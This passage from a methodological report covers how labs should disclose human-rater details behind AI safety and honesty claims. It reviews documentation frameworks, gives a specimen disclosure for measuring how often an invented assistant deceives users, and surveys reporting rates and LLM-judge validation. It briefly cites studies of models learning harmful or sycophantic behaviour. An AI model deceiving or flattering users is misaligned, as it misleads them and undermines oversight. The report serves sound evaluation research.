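| ACL checklist | Papers on language processing | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics |
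| NeurIPS checklist | Papers on machine learning | Instructions, pay, risks to participants and ethics approval |
| Croissant-RAI (Jain and colleagues) | Datasets, in machine-readable form | "Number of human labels per dataset item"; demographics; how final labels relate to individual ones |
| ICML 2025 checklist (Wei and colleagues) | Human baselines | How researchers designed, carried out and reported the baseline |
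| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Chemical and biological tests | Qualifications, affiliation, number and recruitment; "whether grading was blinded"; graders per item; adjudication; agreement |
| Audit Cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Audits of AI systems | Auditors' expertise, selection, pay and conflicts of interest |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Published evaluation results | Broad topics such as "human subjects / ethics" and "scoring & validation" |

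### Details that few frameworks request

Most of these frameworks cover who the raters were, and many cover pay. Far fewer cover blinding. GRRAS and STREAM include it, but datasheets, Croissant-RAI and the ACL checklist do not. HEDS has dozens of questions but none directly about blinding. The closest is about what information raters see during each assessment. A laboratory could truthfully answer "the response, the instructions and a five-point scale" without mentioning that its own name appeared above the response.

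A paper should also report what information was withheld from raters. In the sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, graders did not know whether a person or a model had written each response. That is the right precaution when comparing a model with people. If a paper compares two models, it should report whether graders could tell them apart.

HEDS also omits the number of labels per item, which Croissant-RAI and STREAM both ask for. If ten raters evaluated 1,000 transcripts, the completed HEDS form would record both totals but look the same whether each transcript received one label or ten.

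Under HEDS, researchers also leave excluded raters out of the count. For DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated, the answer would be 104. Another question covers how researchers excluded people, but not how many they excluded. Jain and colleagues do better in their example description of DICES-350 in Croissant-RAI, which gives both the 123 recruits and the 19 removals. However, the extract they publish breaks down only the remaining raters by gender, age and ethnicity, so readers can't tell from it that the removals affected men much more than women.

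Individual labels are the most valuable thing to release, and none of the fields quoted in the table requires them. A datasheet includes a question about whether the creators saved the raw data and where others can find it. In the datasheet for *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of human judgments about faces, the answer is that the authors retain a copy. That may well satisfy the question, but nobody else can recalculate anything from a private copy. GRRAS comes closer by encouraging researchers to publish detailed results where possible, but it leaves them to decide whether to include a stable identifier for each rater.

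The requirements for reporting agreement are often weak as well. STREAM gives half credit to a report that states whether agreement was high, and full credit to one that adds a suitable statistic, with or without a confidence interval. The two raters of the invented laboratory's 1,000 transcripts gave the same label to 96% of them, so the laboratory could truthfully write "agreement was high" and get half credit, although the raters shared only half of their "deceptive" flags. GRRAS is stricter and includes statistical uncertainty among the items to report.

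Hardly any framework covers the whole path from a rater's label to the published claim. HEDS has good questions about the first part, requiring researchers to copy out the exact question and definition raters saw, match their name for the quality being rated to a standard one, and explain how they turned the answers into a score. Belz and Thomson include the matching step because two experiments can use the same name for different qualities. STREAM covers the later part, from a score to a conclusion about risk. A report earns full credit only if it states which scores would suggest a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those thresholds before running the test.

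Papers that make honesty claims usually don't explain how "deceptive" in the rubric relates to "deceived the user" in the headline. To address this, a laboratory could adapt Staufer and colleagues' general question about why the chosen methods measure the intended capability. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not demonstrate validity, although it may contain enough detail to reveal a lack of it.

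### A minimum list

A laboratory that publishes a safety or honesty claim based on human labels should disclose at least the following:

| Entry | What to disclose | What a reader cannot conclude without it | Does it depend on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | How the laboratory chose the items, what it counted, and how the rubric's label relates to the headline | That the figure describes ordinary use, or that raters measured what the headline describes | No |
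| Raters | Relevant expertise, ties to the laboratory, recruitment, training and pay | That raters could recognise the behaviour and had no stake in the result | Partly. Demographics matter most for claims about a community's views or harm to particular groups |
| Instructions and materials | The rubric and form, what raters could see and use, the time they took, blinding, and any AI help | What the label means, or that raters had enough evidence to apply it | Partly. "Deceptive" needs evidence of what the model took to be true, and comparisons between models need blinding |
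| Numbers | Items, raters and labels per item | That another sample or panel would give a similar figure | No |
| Agreement | The full table of labels before discussion, or a named coefficient with its interval and the agreement on each class | That raters identified the same cases | Partly. If raters represent a divided public, low agreement may be a finding rather than a fault |
| Accuracy | Results on items with known answers, separately for each class | That raters who agree are right | Yes. Claims about facts or honesty need it, but pure value judgments have no answer key |
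| Disagreement | The aggregation rule, who adjudicated and what they saw, and the figure under other reasonable rules | That the figure would survive a different rule | No |
| Exclusions | How many raters, items and labels the laboratory removed, when and why, and the figure with them restored | That the removals did not produce the result | No |
| Judge validation | The judge's version and prompt, how the laboratory drew the human sample, and the judge's errors on each class and each model | That people would have produced a similar count | Yes. It applies only if an LLM judge supplied the labels |
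| Release | Each rater's labels with an anonymous identifier, and the items where this is safe | That the laboratory calculated its figures correctly | Partly. Private or hazardous items may have to go to an auditor instead |

An entry can be short, and it can report that something wasn't done. If one of the researchers labelled everything alone, the agreement entry is "one rater, no agreement measured". Readers can then treat the reported figure as one person's judgment, which may be all a small study needs. STREAM similarly lets a developer that never compared its automated grader with people earn full credit for that criterion by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because they score the quality of the reporting, not of the test.

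The amount of detail should also depend on the stakes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's potential impact and risk. One line per entry would do for a claim that a prototype refuses fewer harmless requests than the previous one. A claim that justifies releasing a model to millions of people needs the full table of labels and the results on known answers.

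### Pay, consent and distressing material

Pay is partly a question of fairness. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys that put median pay on crowdwork platforms at roughly $2 an hour. They also cite a report that found workers spent 18 unpaid minutes, on tasks such as looking for work, for every paid hour. At that ratio, an advertised $15 an hour comes to about $11.50 per hour worked. A paper should therefore state the hourly rate, how the researchers calculated it, and whether it covered training.

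Payment conditions can also affect the labels. The report that counted the unpaid minutes also found that 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Díaz and colleagues describe workers who try to guess what the person who set an ambiguous task would want. Fear of rejection gives them another reason to guess. If a laboratory withholds pay from raters whose labels look unusual, high agreement among its raters may partly reflect caution. The raters for *A View From Somewhere* earned $15 an hour for the main tasks whether or not their work passed the quality checks, which removes that incentive. A datasheet can state the payment conditions in one sentence.

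Raters who work on safety claims often have to read violent or sexual material. Díaz and colleagues report that crowdworkers frequently cannot tell beforehand whether a job contains such material, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from talking about it afterwards, even to get support. ACL guidance tells authors to report any such risk, along with details of consent and whether participants were debriefed.

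Warnings are hard to get right. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 people who create crowdsourcing tasks, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings and a real choice about whether to continue. Some task designers worried that detailed warnings would deter people. Research on social media also suggests that warnings can make some people more anxious, especially those who have experienced trauma.

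The task designers' worry is a poor reason to keep raters uninformed, but warnings can affect the ratings. If 10 of 30 recruits withdraw after a warning about sexual violence, the remaining 20 may find such material less disturbing than the original group would have, and may rate it as less harmful. Letting raters skip upsetting items creates a similar problem, because those items end up with fewer labels. A laboratory should still give the warning and the option to skip, and should report the warning's wording, how many people withdrew and how many items raters skipped.

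Raters' consent to release their data is easiest to obtain before the work begins. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators how they obtained consent and whether people can later revoke it. The raters for *A View From Somewhere* agreed to the publication of their responses along with their age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry. A laboratory that forgets to ask for consent may be unable to release its most useful data.

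### A specimen disclosure

For the invented laboratory's claim, a full disclosure could look like this:

> In October, raters found that the assistant had deceived the user in 40 of 1,000 conversations (4%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 5.4%). The laboratory drew the conversations at random from that month's English-language use. Two software testers labelled every conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. A labelling firm chose all three from nine applicants, using a test of 30 conversations that laboratory staff had already labelled. None had worked for the laboratory before. They trained for three hours and earned $30 an hour, including training, whether or not the laboratory kept their labels. The firm warned them in writing about violent and sexual content, and nobody withdrew. They could skip any conversation without losing pay, but skipped none. Raters answered the question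 "Did the assistant deceive the user?" They answered yes if the assistant gave the user a false impression although its log or written reasoning contained the correct information. Careless guesses did not count, and raters did not have to establish intent. They saw the whole conversation, the log and the reasoning, but not the model's name. The first two raters could not see each other's labels. Raters had no time limit and took a median of four minutes per conversation. The laboratory told all three not to use AI tools, but did not check. Before adjudication, both raters flagged 20 conversations, each flagged another 20 alone, and neither flagged 940. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.62), and agreement on "deceptive" was 0.50. The third rater saw both labels and upheld 20 of the 40 disputed flags. Counting only shared flags would give a rate of 2%, and counting every flag would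 give 6%. The laboratory also mixed in 40 conversations beyond the 1,000, of which earlier investigations had found 20 deceptive and 20 honest. Under the same procedure, raters flagged 15 of the deceptive ones and none of the honest ones. Before labelling began, the laboratory replaced 12 conversations that contained medical details. It removed no raters or labels afterwards. It has published the rubric, the form and all 2,040 labels for the 1,000 conversations, with an anonymous identifier for each rater. The conversations are private. An outside auditor, whom the laboratory paid, read all 1,000 and recalculated every figure above.

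This disclosure fits on a page and helps a critical reader examine the result. Half of the 40 deceptive conversations depend on the third rater, who saw the earlier labels and worked alone. With a stricter or more lenient third rater, the headline rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 6%. The staff's test may also have favoured applicants who share the staff's idea of deception. That is reasonable if the laboratory wants its own policy applied, but would be a problem if the laboratory presented the raters as typical users.

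The results on known answers suggest that 4% is too low. If raters catch 15 of every 20 deceptive conversations and flag no honest ones, the true rate is about 5.3%. With only 20 test cases, the share they catch could be from about 53% to 89%, which would put the true rate between 4.5% and 7.5%. Past investigations may also have found the more obvious cases, which would make the true rate higher still. On the other hand, 20 honest test cases are too few to rule out some false flags among the 40.

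The evidence therefore supports the claim that "raters found deception in 4% of conversations", but not that "the assistant deceives users 4% of the time". Because the definition of deception did not require raters to establish intent, the laboratory also should not describe the 40 conversations as attempts to manipulate users.

### What an auditor can see instead

Laboratories have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, including raters' privacy. In a panel of three specialists, a profession, a nationality and an age may identify someone. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit anything likely to identify individual graders, and Staufer and colleagues suggest describing auditors' backgrounds in anonymous, aggregated form. Raters' labels carry less risk if the laboratory publishes them under identifiers such as "rater 7" and keeps detailed demographic profiles separate. A colleague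 may still recognise someone's written comments, so the laboratory should check free text before releasing it.

Hazardous content is a stronger reason for secrecy. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain the instructions that its designers want to keep out of circulation. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold such items and describe how they created and validated them, possibly with synthetic examples. STREAM includes a model example that blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows the question's structure and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

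These precautions apply mostly to the items. The raters' qualifications, the number of labels per item and the table of agreement would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Hazardous content is therefore a weak reason for a laboratory to withhold everything about its raters.

The AAIMES Network also recommends keeping part of a test private, because published items may end up in the training data of later models and no longer be a fair test. Here too, a laboratory can publish the labels and an identifier for each item while withholding the text.

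Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. A company may not want competitors to copy a rubric that took months to write, and a detailed rubric might help users get around the model's safeguards. But without the rubric, readers don't know what "deceptive" or "unsafe" means. STREAM allows shortened or redacted grading instructions, which is a sensible compromise if the public version still defines each label and includes a few borderline examples. If a laboratory can't disclose that, it should narrow its claim to something like "4% of conversations broke our internal policy". The labelling firm's name is less important, and a laboratory can withhold it and still publish the hourly pay.

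For details that really must stay private, the AAIMES Network distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developer of the system. A laboratory could divide its disclosure as follows:

| Sensitive detail | For the public | For an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' identities | Qualifications and ties to the laboratory, in aggregate | Names, contracts and evidence of qualifications |
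| Demographics | Totals for each group, if the groups are large enough | Individual profiles linked to labels, within the terms of consent |
| Hazardous items | How many there are, who wrote them, and a redacted or synthetic example | The full items and the model's responses |
| Confidential rubric | The definition of each label and some borderline examples | The complete rubric and every revision |
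| Users' conversations | Labels without the text | The conversations, on the laboratory's own computers |

Under STREAM's procedure for this, the developer states in its report that it gave the specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. The statement is much more useful if it describes what the auditor did than if it only confirms that the auditor received the transcripts. For example, it could report that the auditor relabelled 100 transcripts without seeing the original labels and agreed with 97 of them. That would give readers evidence, although they would also want to know how many of the 100 were deceptive.

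Moving sensitive details from the public to an auditor helps only if readers have reason to trust the auditor, so they need to know something about the auditor too. Audit Cards are useful for this. Staufer and colleagues include questions about who chose the auditors, whether the company had paid them before, and what their contracts stopped them from revealing. They examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025. Only three gave any details of this kind, and those tended to describe the terms for people who supplied human baselines rather than for the main auditing team.

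### Cost and box-ticking

Shimorina and Belz (2022) report in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* that users of the first version of HEDS found most of it straightforward but still a considerable burden. Researchers also have little incentive to fill in the form, since most of the benefit goes to later researchers. Shimorina and Belz expected many people to avoid the form unless a conference required it, and planned a version that would take half the effort.

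Much of the minimum list takes little work to report, because a laboratory that has run a competent study already has a rubric, a contract with its raters and a file of labels. McCaslin and colleagues drafted their own answers to the STREAM criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. The specimen above describes about 140 hours of labelling, and writing it up should take an afternoon. Some entries, such as a second label for every transcript or a set of items with known answers, are expensive, but they are part of doing the evaluation well. A laboratory that can't afford them can disclose that it didn't do them.

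Belz and Thomson recommend completing HEDS after the design is final but before the experiment starts, and updating it afterwards. Researchers then don't have to reconstruct the training or the exclusion rules from memory months later. It is also harder for them to choose an aggregation rule after seeing which one gives the most favorable figure.

Reuel and colleagues argue that documentation checklists make people repeat work they have already done for other documents, and are seldom widely adopted. Their Evaluation Cards instead collect information that is already public, and they consider even a partly filled card useful. This makes gaps visible at a scale that no manual form could match. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields had any content. But the cards may miss gaps in information about raters. They directly include only items that are likely to appear in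 published material, so details that laboratories habitually leave out may never become fields, and their absence would go unrecorded.

An equally common objection is that people fill in forms as a formality. The designers have tried to prevent this through wording. Gebru and colleagues phrased their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want them used as a checklist. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions about how a test was developed with specific ones, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two real reports and revised the criteria after their feedback.

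Since the EMNLP 2025 conference, the ACL has published each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix, which adds some pressure to answer accurately. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warns that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, which gives them less reason to answer falsely.

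Machine-readable fields can still contain poor answers. In the DICES-350 example, the Croissant-RAI field for the labelling platform contains "Crowdworker annotators with task specific UI", which doesn't name a platform. Another example by Jain and colleagues describes a large text collection for training language models, but its field for biases mentions safety ratings "for each conversation", which seems to describe DICES instead. Software could confirm that both fields are filled in, but a person has to check whether the answers are right. Careful researchers made these mistakes in their own demonstration, so authors in a hurry are likely to make more.

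The best protection is to request things that are hard to supply without having done the work. Anyone can say "yes" when asked whether they measured agreement, but filling in the full table of labels requires counting them. A dishonest laboratory could invent the counts, but they would have to match the kappa, the headline rate and the published labels, and an auditor could check them against the original files.

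## How often published papers report these details

Most published papers leave out more than half of what a reader needs to assess their human labels. The evidence comes mainly from audits of language-processing research, in which people or language models recorded what each paper disclosed. These audits cover many of the entries on the minimum list, but none is limited to alignment research.

### What papers disclose and what they omit

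Mei and colleagues began with 9,172 papers from five series of language-processing conferences. They used keywords and three language models to narrow these to 1,891 in which people judged long generated texts, such as summaries or chatbot replies. Five of the researchers then read a sample from 2024 and 2025 and found 284 papers that qualified. They checked the first human evaluation in each against 20 criteria. The median paper met 7, only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but the researchers expected most papers to meet about 15 or 16.

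Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. They counted each labelling task separately, because one paper may use crowdworkers for one task and its own authors for another. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 phrases such as "human evaluation", then had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extract 26 kinds of information from each paper. This produced records of 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

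| Detail | Share that disclose it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the raters, such as students or crowdworkers | 90.4% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Number of items | 85% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Number of raters | 77% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Instructions, in any form | 52% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
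| Agreement between raters | 46% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Recruitment platform | 35% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Instructions complete enough to repeat the work | 34.1% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Method of settling disagreements | 30% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Pay | 29% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
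| Rater training | 18.7% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Ethics review | 11% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Confidence interval or similar statistic | 10% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Removal of poor-quality labels | 6% of papers | Mei and colleagues |

None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

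The recruitment figures of 90.4% and 35% are compatible because they measure different things. A paper that says "three graduate students" discloses the source of its raters without naming a recruitment platform. The two figures for instructions differ for a similar reason. The expertise figure is probably too high, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues had a separate category for tasks that need no special knowledge, and a paper could be placed there without mentioning expertise.

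Some of the figures are low partly because they include studies that had nothing to report. Mei and colleagues recorded "no" and "not applicable" as the same answer, so a study that removed no labels counts among the 94% that report no removals. Similarly, a study with one rater has no agreement to report. But even among papers that reported having more than one rater, only 51% gave an agreement figure.

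Neither audit recorded how often papers release each rater's labels or report whether raters knew which model they were judging, how long they took, or how accurate they were on items with known answers. These are some of the most useful entries on the minimum list.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that many human evaluations can't be fully reproduced because the published accounts omit essential information about raters, materials and procedures. They cite, among other evidence, a 2023 paper by Anja Belz and colleagues. Its title begins *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors*, which suggests that asking authors for the missing details doesn't always work.

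### How reliable the audits are

The audits also depend on labels, and their own disclosures have gaps. Mei and colleagues measured agreement on five papers at the end of their training period. Their methods section reports that raters agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. A later sample paragraph, meant to show other researchers how to report such a study, gives 73% and 0.54. For multiple-choice questions, the methods section gives a kappa of 0.52 or 0.46, depending on the type of question, while the sample paragraph gives one between 0.25 and 0.3. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two describe different calculations.

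Agreement on yes-or-no questions was moderate in both versions, so small differences between criteria mean little. The difference between 85% for reporting the number of items and 11% for reporting ethics review is much too large to come from labelling errors alone. One of the lead authors also rechecked 105 papers that other people had labelled.

The 46% figure for agreement has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 52%. An appendix to the paper lists standard errors of around 0.001, which would imply a far narrower interval. Those values seem to measure the precision of the computer resampling rather than the uncertainty from reading only 284 papers. The caption to the paper's main chart gives more plausible standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03.

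Kunilovskaya and colleagues relied on an LLM judge, which they validated against human labels. At least two people labelled each of 72 tasks from 41 papers and settled their disagreements. The model's average alpha with the final labels was 0.606, compared with 0.585 between people. This comparison favours the model, because settling disagreements had already removed some of the human error from the final labels. The researchers therefore also compared the model with people's original labels. It matched those 74.8% of the time, while people matched each other 79.2% of the time.

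The choice of validation papers is a bigger concern. The researchers began with 61 and dropped 20 because people disagreed about how many labelling tasks a paper contained or because its structure was too complicated. Papers on open-ended text generation, the topic closest to chatbot evaluation, made up 10% of the validation set but 44% of the main collection. The model may therefore be less accurate on the papers most relevant to this report.

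The model was also unreliable on some details. Its alpha was 0.69 for rater training but only 0.38 for the source of the raters and 0.40 for their expertise, the two details with the highest reporting rates. These errors may have little effect on the reporting rates, since mistaking "students" for "a mixed group" doesn't change whether a paper counts as having reported the detail.

Papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract may describe it more fully than others. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their collection with a random sample from the same conferences. The significant differences went in both directions, averaging 5.2 percentage points, with a maximum of 18. The researchers still warn that their rates may be optimistic.

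### Evaluations and datasets

To compare tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated a reportage score for each one:

**reportage score = details reported / details applicable**

Ten details, including the instructions, training, pay and number of items, apply to every task. Others apply only to some tasks. For example, agreement between raters counts only if there was more than one rater, and screening of crowdworkers only if the researchers used them. For subjective topics such as toxicity and bias, the list also includes raters' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. A paper that reports 6 of 12 applicable details scores 0.5.

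The score makes different kinds of studies easier to compare, but it weights every detail equally. A paper can therefore offset missing instructions by stating its raters' level of education, although readers usually need the instructions far more.

Tasks that created a dataset scored higher throughout the period than tasks that evaluated a model's outputs. Reports of evaluations more often omitted recruitment, pay, training and quality control. One likely reason is that other researchers will use a dataset and want to know where its labels came from, while a human evaluation may fill one table near the end of a paper about something else. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suspect that authors who rate outputs themselves sometimes don't say so.

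This is a problem for safety claims, because most of them come from model evaluations. Papers on subjective topics were no better documented overall, even though a rater's background is most likely to affect the label on those topics. Fewer than 35% of these papers reported that their raters were native speakers of the language.

### Whether the ACL checklist helped

The ACL introduced its checklist for authors in 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for an effect with an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to the years before a change and tests whether the level or slope differs afterwards. Their model has this form:

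**score = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time × after)**

"After" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. If time is counted from 2022, b is the slope before the checklist, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in slope.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, took a modest step up in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The data are not enough to establish that the checklist failed or that it slowed progress.

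The conclusion depends on how reporting would have changed without the checklist. The study has no comparison group of similar conferences that never adopted one, and instead extends the trend from only four earlier years in a straight line. That forecast is doubtful because the score can't exceed 1, and reporting might have levelled off anyway, especially if authors add the easiest details first.

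The effect of the ACL checklist is also hard to date. The NeurIPS checklist it drew on had been in use since 2021, and reporting in some kinds of study rose sharply around then. If authors were already responding to the idea of a checklist, part of the benefit falls in the "before" period and makes the forecast too steep. ACL conferences also adopted the checklist at different times, which would spread out any jump.

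The score may hide an effect of the checklist because it includes rater training and agreement, which aren't among the checklist's main questions about raters. Even if papers reported pay more often, the average might not show it, because authors had no new reason to report training or agreement.

A change in the mix of papers is a less convincing explanation. Poorly documented model evaluations became much more common after 2022, which would lower the average. But scores for evaluations and datasets levelled off at about the same time, so the mix can't be the full explanation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that three major conferences started with different scores and ended with similar ones, and suggest that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform. That is possible, although the scores had begun to converge before 2022.

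The evidence makes a large, sudden improvement unlikely, but the checklist may have helped a little or not at all. The evidence is stronger that it did not fix the problem. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, only 29% mentioned pay and 11% mentioned an ethics review, although the checklist includes questions about both.

### The 94% figure for safety benchmarks

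Of these studies, Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks is the closest to alignment research. They report that 198 of the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, most of them through a disclaimer. They included any source of uncertainty, such as random variation in a model's answers or the choice of test items, so 94% is not the share that report how well their raters agreed. A benchmark could be counted for warning that results may change with the wording of a prompt, even if one person had labelled everything.

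In a later paper, *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) come close to making this mistake. They write that 94% of the benchmarks "disclosed uncertainty about the labels of benchmark items", often by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. Yu and colleagues do say that practical efforts tend to focus on the reliability of raters and judges, through voting and agreement statistics, but they don't say how many benchmarks do this, so their review doesn't show how often rater agreement is reported.

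Acknowledging uncertainty is much easier than measuring it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks of all kinds. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The gap between 94% and 16% shows that a disclaimer tells the reader little, but it isn't a precise measure because the two reviews covered different papers and asked different questions.

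The 94% is also a rough figure. Yu and colleagues read benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns. That is a good way to identify the range of problems, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and they describe their counts as indicative.

Interviews by Li and colleagues suggest why developers may find agreement awkward to report. One developer of a mental-health benchmark had clinical experts who still struggled to agree on what was harmful after several group discussions and rounds of labelling. Another saw disagreement as inherent to safety. Five interviews can't show which view is more common. A developer who sees disagreement as a fault may discard the disputed items, while one who sees it as information has reason to keep them. Readers need to know whether developers kept these items, because a model may behave worst on them.

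### How often papers validate their LLM judges

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used several language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 of them on text-generation tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and translation. Fewer than 1% of these 3,334 papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

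Only 254 papers compared their judge with human evaluation. How bad that sounds depends on the denominator:

| Papers counted | Number | Share that compared the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers that used an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers that used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the first figure, whose denominator includes thousands of papers that had no judge to validate. The second is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a judge's results have human support. The paper also reports that 16% of papers in 2025 validated a judge. Since 46% used one, about 35% of the papers that used a judge validated it.

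Many of the missing comparisons would have taken almost no extra work. Of the 179 papers that used both methods without comparing them, 76% had people and the judge assess at least one of the same qualities. Those papers probably already had most of the necessary labels, though the people and the judge may have rated different items.

The 37.4% could be somewhat too low or too high. Yang and colleagues looked for comparisons only in papers that used both methods, so a paper that relied on someone else's validation of the same judge counts as having none. Human readers checked 90 papers and agreed with the automated extraction on 88.9% of them about whether a comparison was present.

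Even when papers compare judges with people, the two don't always agree well. In 70 papers that people read closely, judges' scores for overall quality correlated moderately well with human scores, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower. Researchers also tended to use judges rather than people to assess helpfulness and the absence of toxic language in dialogue. Safety claims depend on qualities like these, so a good correlation on overall quality would only weakly support such claims.

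Papers also often give poor descriptions of the people who validate judges. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when researchers used human evaluation for this purpose. A paper can therefore be among the 37.4% and still give readers little reason to trust the human labels used in its comparison.

### How far the figures apply to alignment papers

A limited literature search found no audit of rater reporting that covers only alignment papers. The closest is an audit by Mei and colleagues, which includes 26 papers on "safety and jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). They chart reporting by topic, but their text gives no rate for this group. The keywords they used to assign papers to it also included "hallucination" and "privacy", so a paper about factual errors in summaries could count as safety research. Anyone could calculate a rate from the data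 they released, but it would be very imprecise. If 12 of the 26 papers reported agreement, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 65%.

The general figures are a reasonable starting point, because alignment researchers often ask people to judge the same kind of material, long texts written by a model. The rates may well be too high for alignment work, though. Much of it consists of model evaluations, which were the worst documented, and some of it appears as preprints or company reports, which don't have to include a conference checklist. Reporting could also be better in alignment work, because researchers who study deception have more reason than most to think about what their labels mean, and a small panel of specialists is easy to describe. These are only reasons to expect the rates to differ.

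A proper audit of alignment papers looks affordable. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three annotators screened 790 papers by title and abstract and identified 497 that focused on alignment. Titles and abstracts seldom contain details about raters, but the list would be a good starting point. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 on automated extraction from 1,995 papers, or about €4 each, and an estimated €6,300 in staff time on the hand-labelled papers. At those prices, extracting the same details from all 497 alignment papers would cost about €2,000, and hand-labelling a similar set of papers would bring the total to a little over €8,000.

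## What recent alignment papers and laboratory reports disclose

A paper can report most of the details on a checklist and still leave its main result unsupported if its raters checked something other than the figure it publishes. Six alignment papers from 2026 show how this happens. All six used an LLM judge to label most of their data and had people label a sample to check the judge's labels.

One reader selected these papers because they compare a judge with people, and coded them without a second reader checking the work. This selection favours papers that disclose. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, only 37% of papers that used a judge made this comparison, and the rest could not have entered this group. The tables below therefore show what relatively open papers disclose, not how common each practice is. "Not found" means the reader found no such detail in the paper's account of its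 human ratings. It may appear elsewhere, for example in a code repository.

### Who rated, and what they saw

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on simulated user feedback and measured how far each learned to give harmful or sycophantic answers to users who would reward such answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour that may encourage emotional dependence, such as flattery or claims to have feelings.

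The other three papers concern harmful or unsafe assistance. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help with research misconduct. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety of models' written reasoning with that of their final answers. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice hazards that emerge during an ordinary conversation, such as preparing salad on a board that has held raw chicken.

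| Paper | Raters | Items | Raters per item | Hidden from raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | 3, all authors | 150 responses | 3 | Model, training stage and judge's score |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 1, identity not found | 105 responses | 1 | Model, user's request, system prompt and judge's label |
| Huang and colleagues | 6, from the research group | 90 responses, then 180 more | 2 | Not found |
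| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 3, not described in the main text | 1,000 responses | 3 | Not in the main text |
| Li and colleagues | 3, identities not found | 80 reasoning traces and answers | 3 | Not found |
| Deng and colleagues | Not found | 300 conversations | Not found | Not found |

The raters these papers identify are authors or close colleagues. That is reasonable if their job is to apply the researchers' own definitions. But colleagues have discussed those definitions and may want the judge to pass, so they may agree more than outsiders would.

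Readers can also miss this information. In the appendix on human agreement, Huang and colleagues write that they "recruited six annotators", which could mean they hired strangers. They say in their ethics statement that the annotators were members of the research group.

The six papers disclose more about their rubrics. All of them publish the judge's instructions or definitions of the labels, so readers can usually work out what a label means.

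| Paper | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Alpha 0.81 | Alpha 0.79 | Compared each rater, and the judge, with the mean of the other two raters |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Not measured | 69%, kappa 0.56 | Kept the original labels and analysed every disagreement |
| Huang and colleagues, first study | 89%, kappa 0.76 | 87%, kappa 0.71 | Compared the judge with each rater separately |
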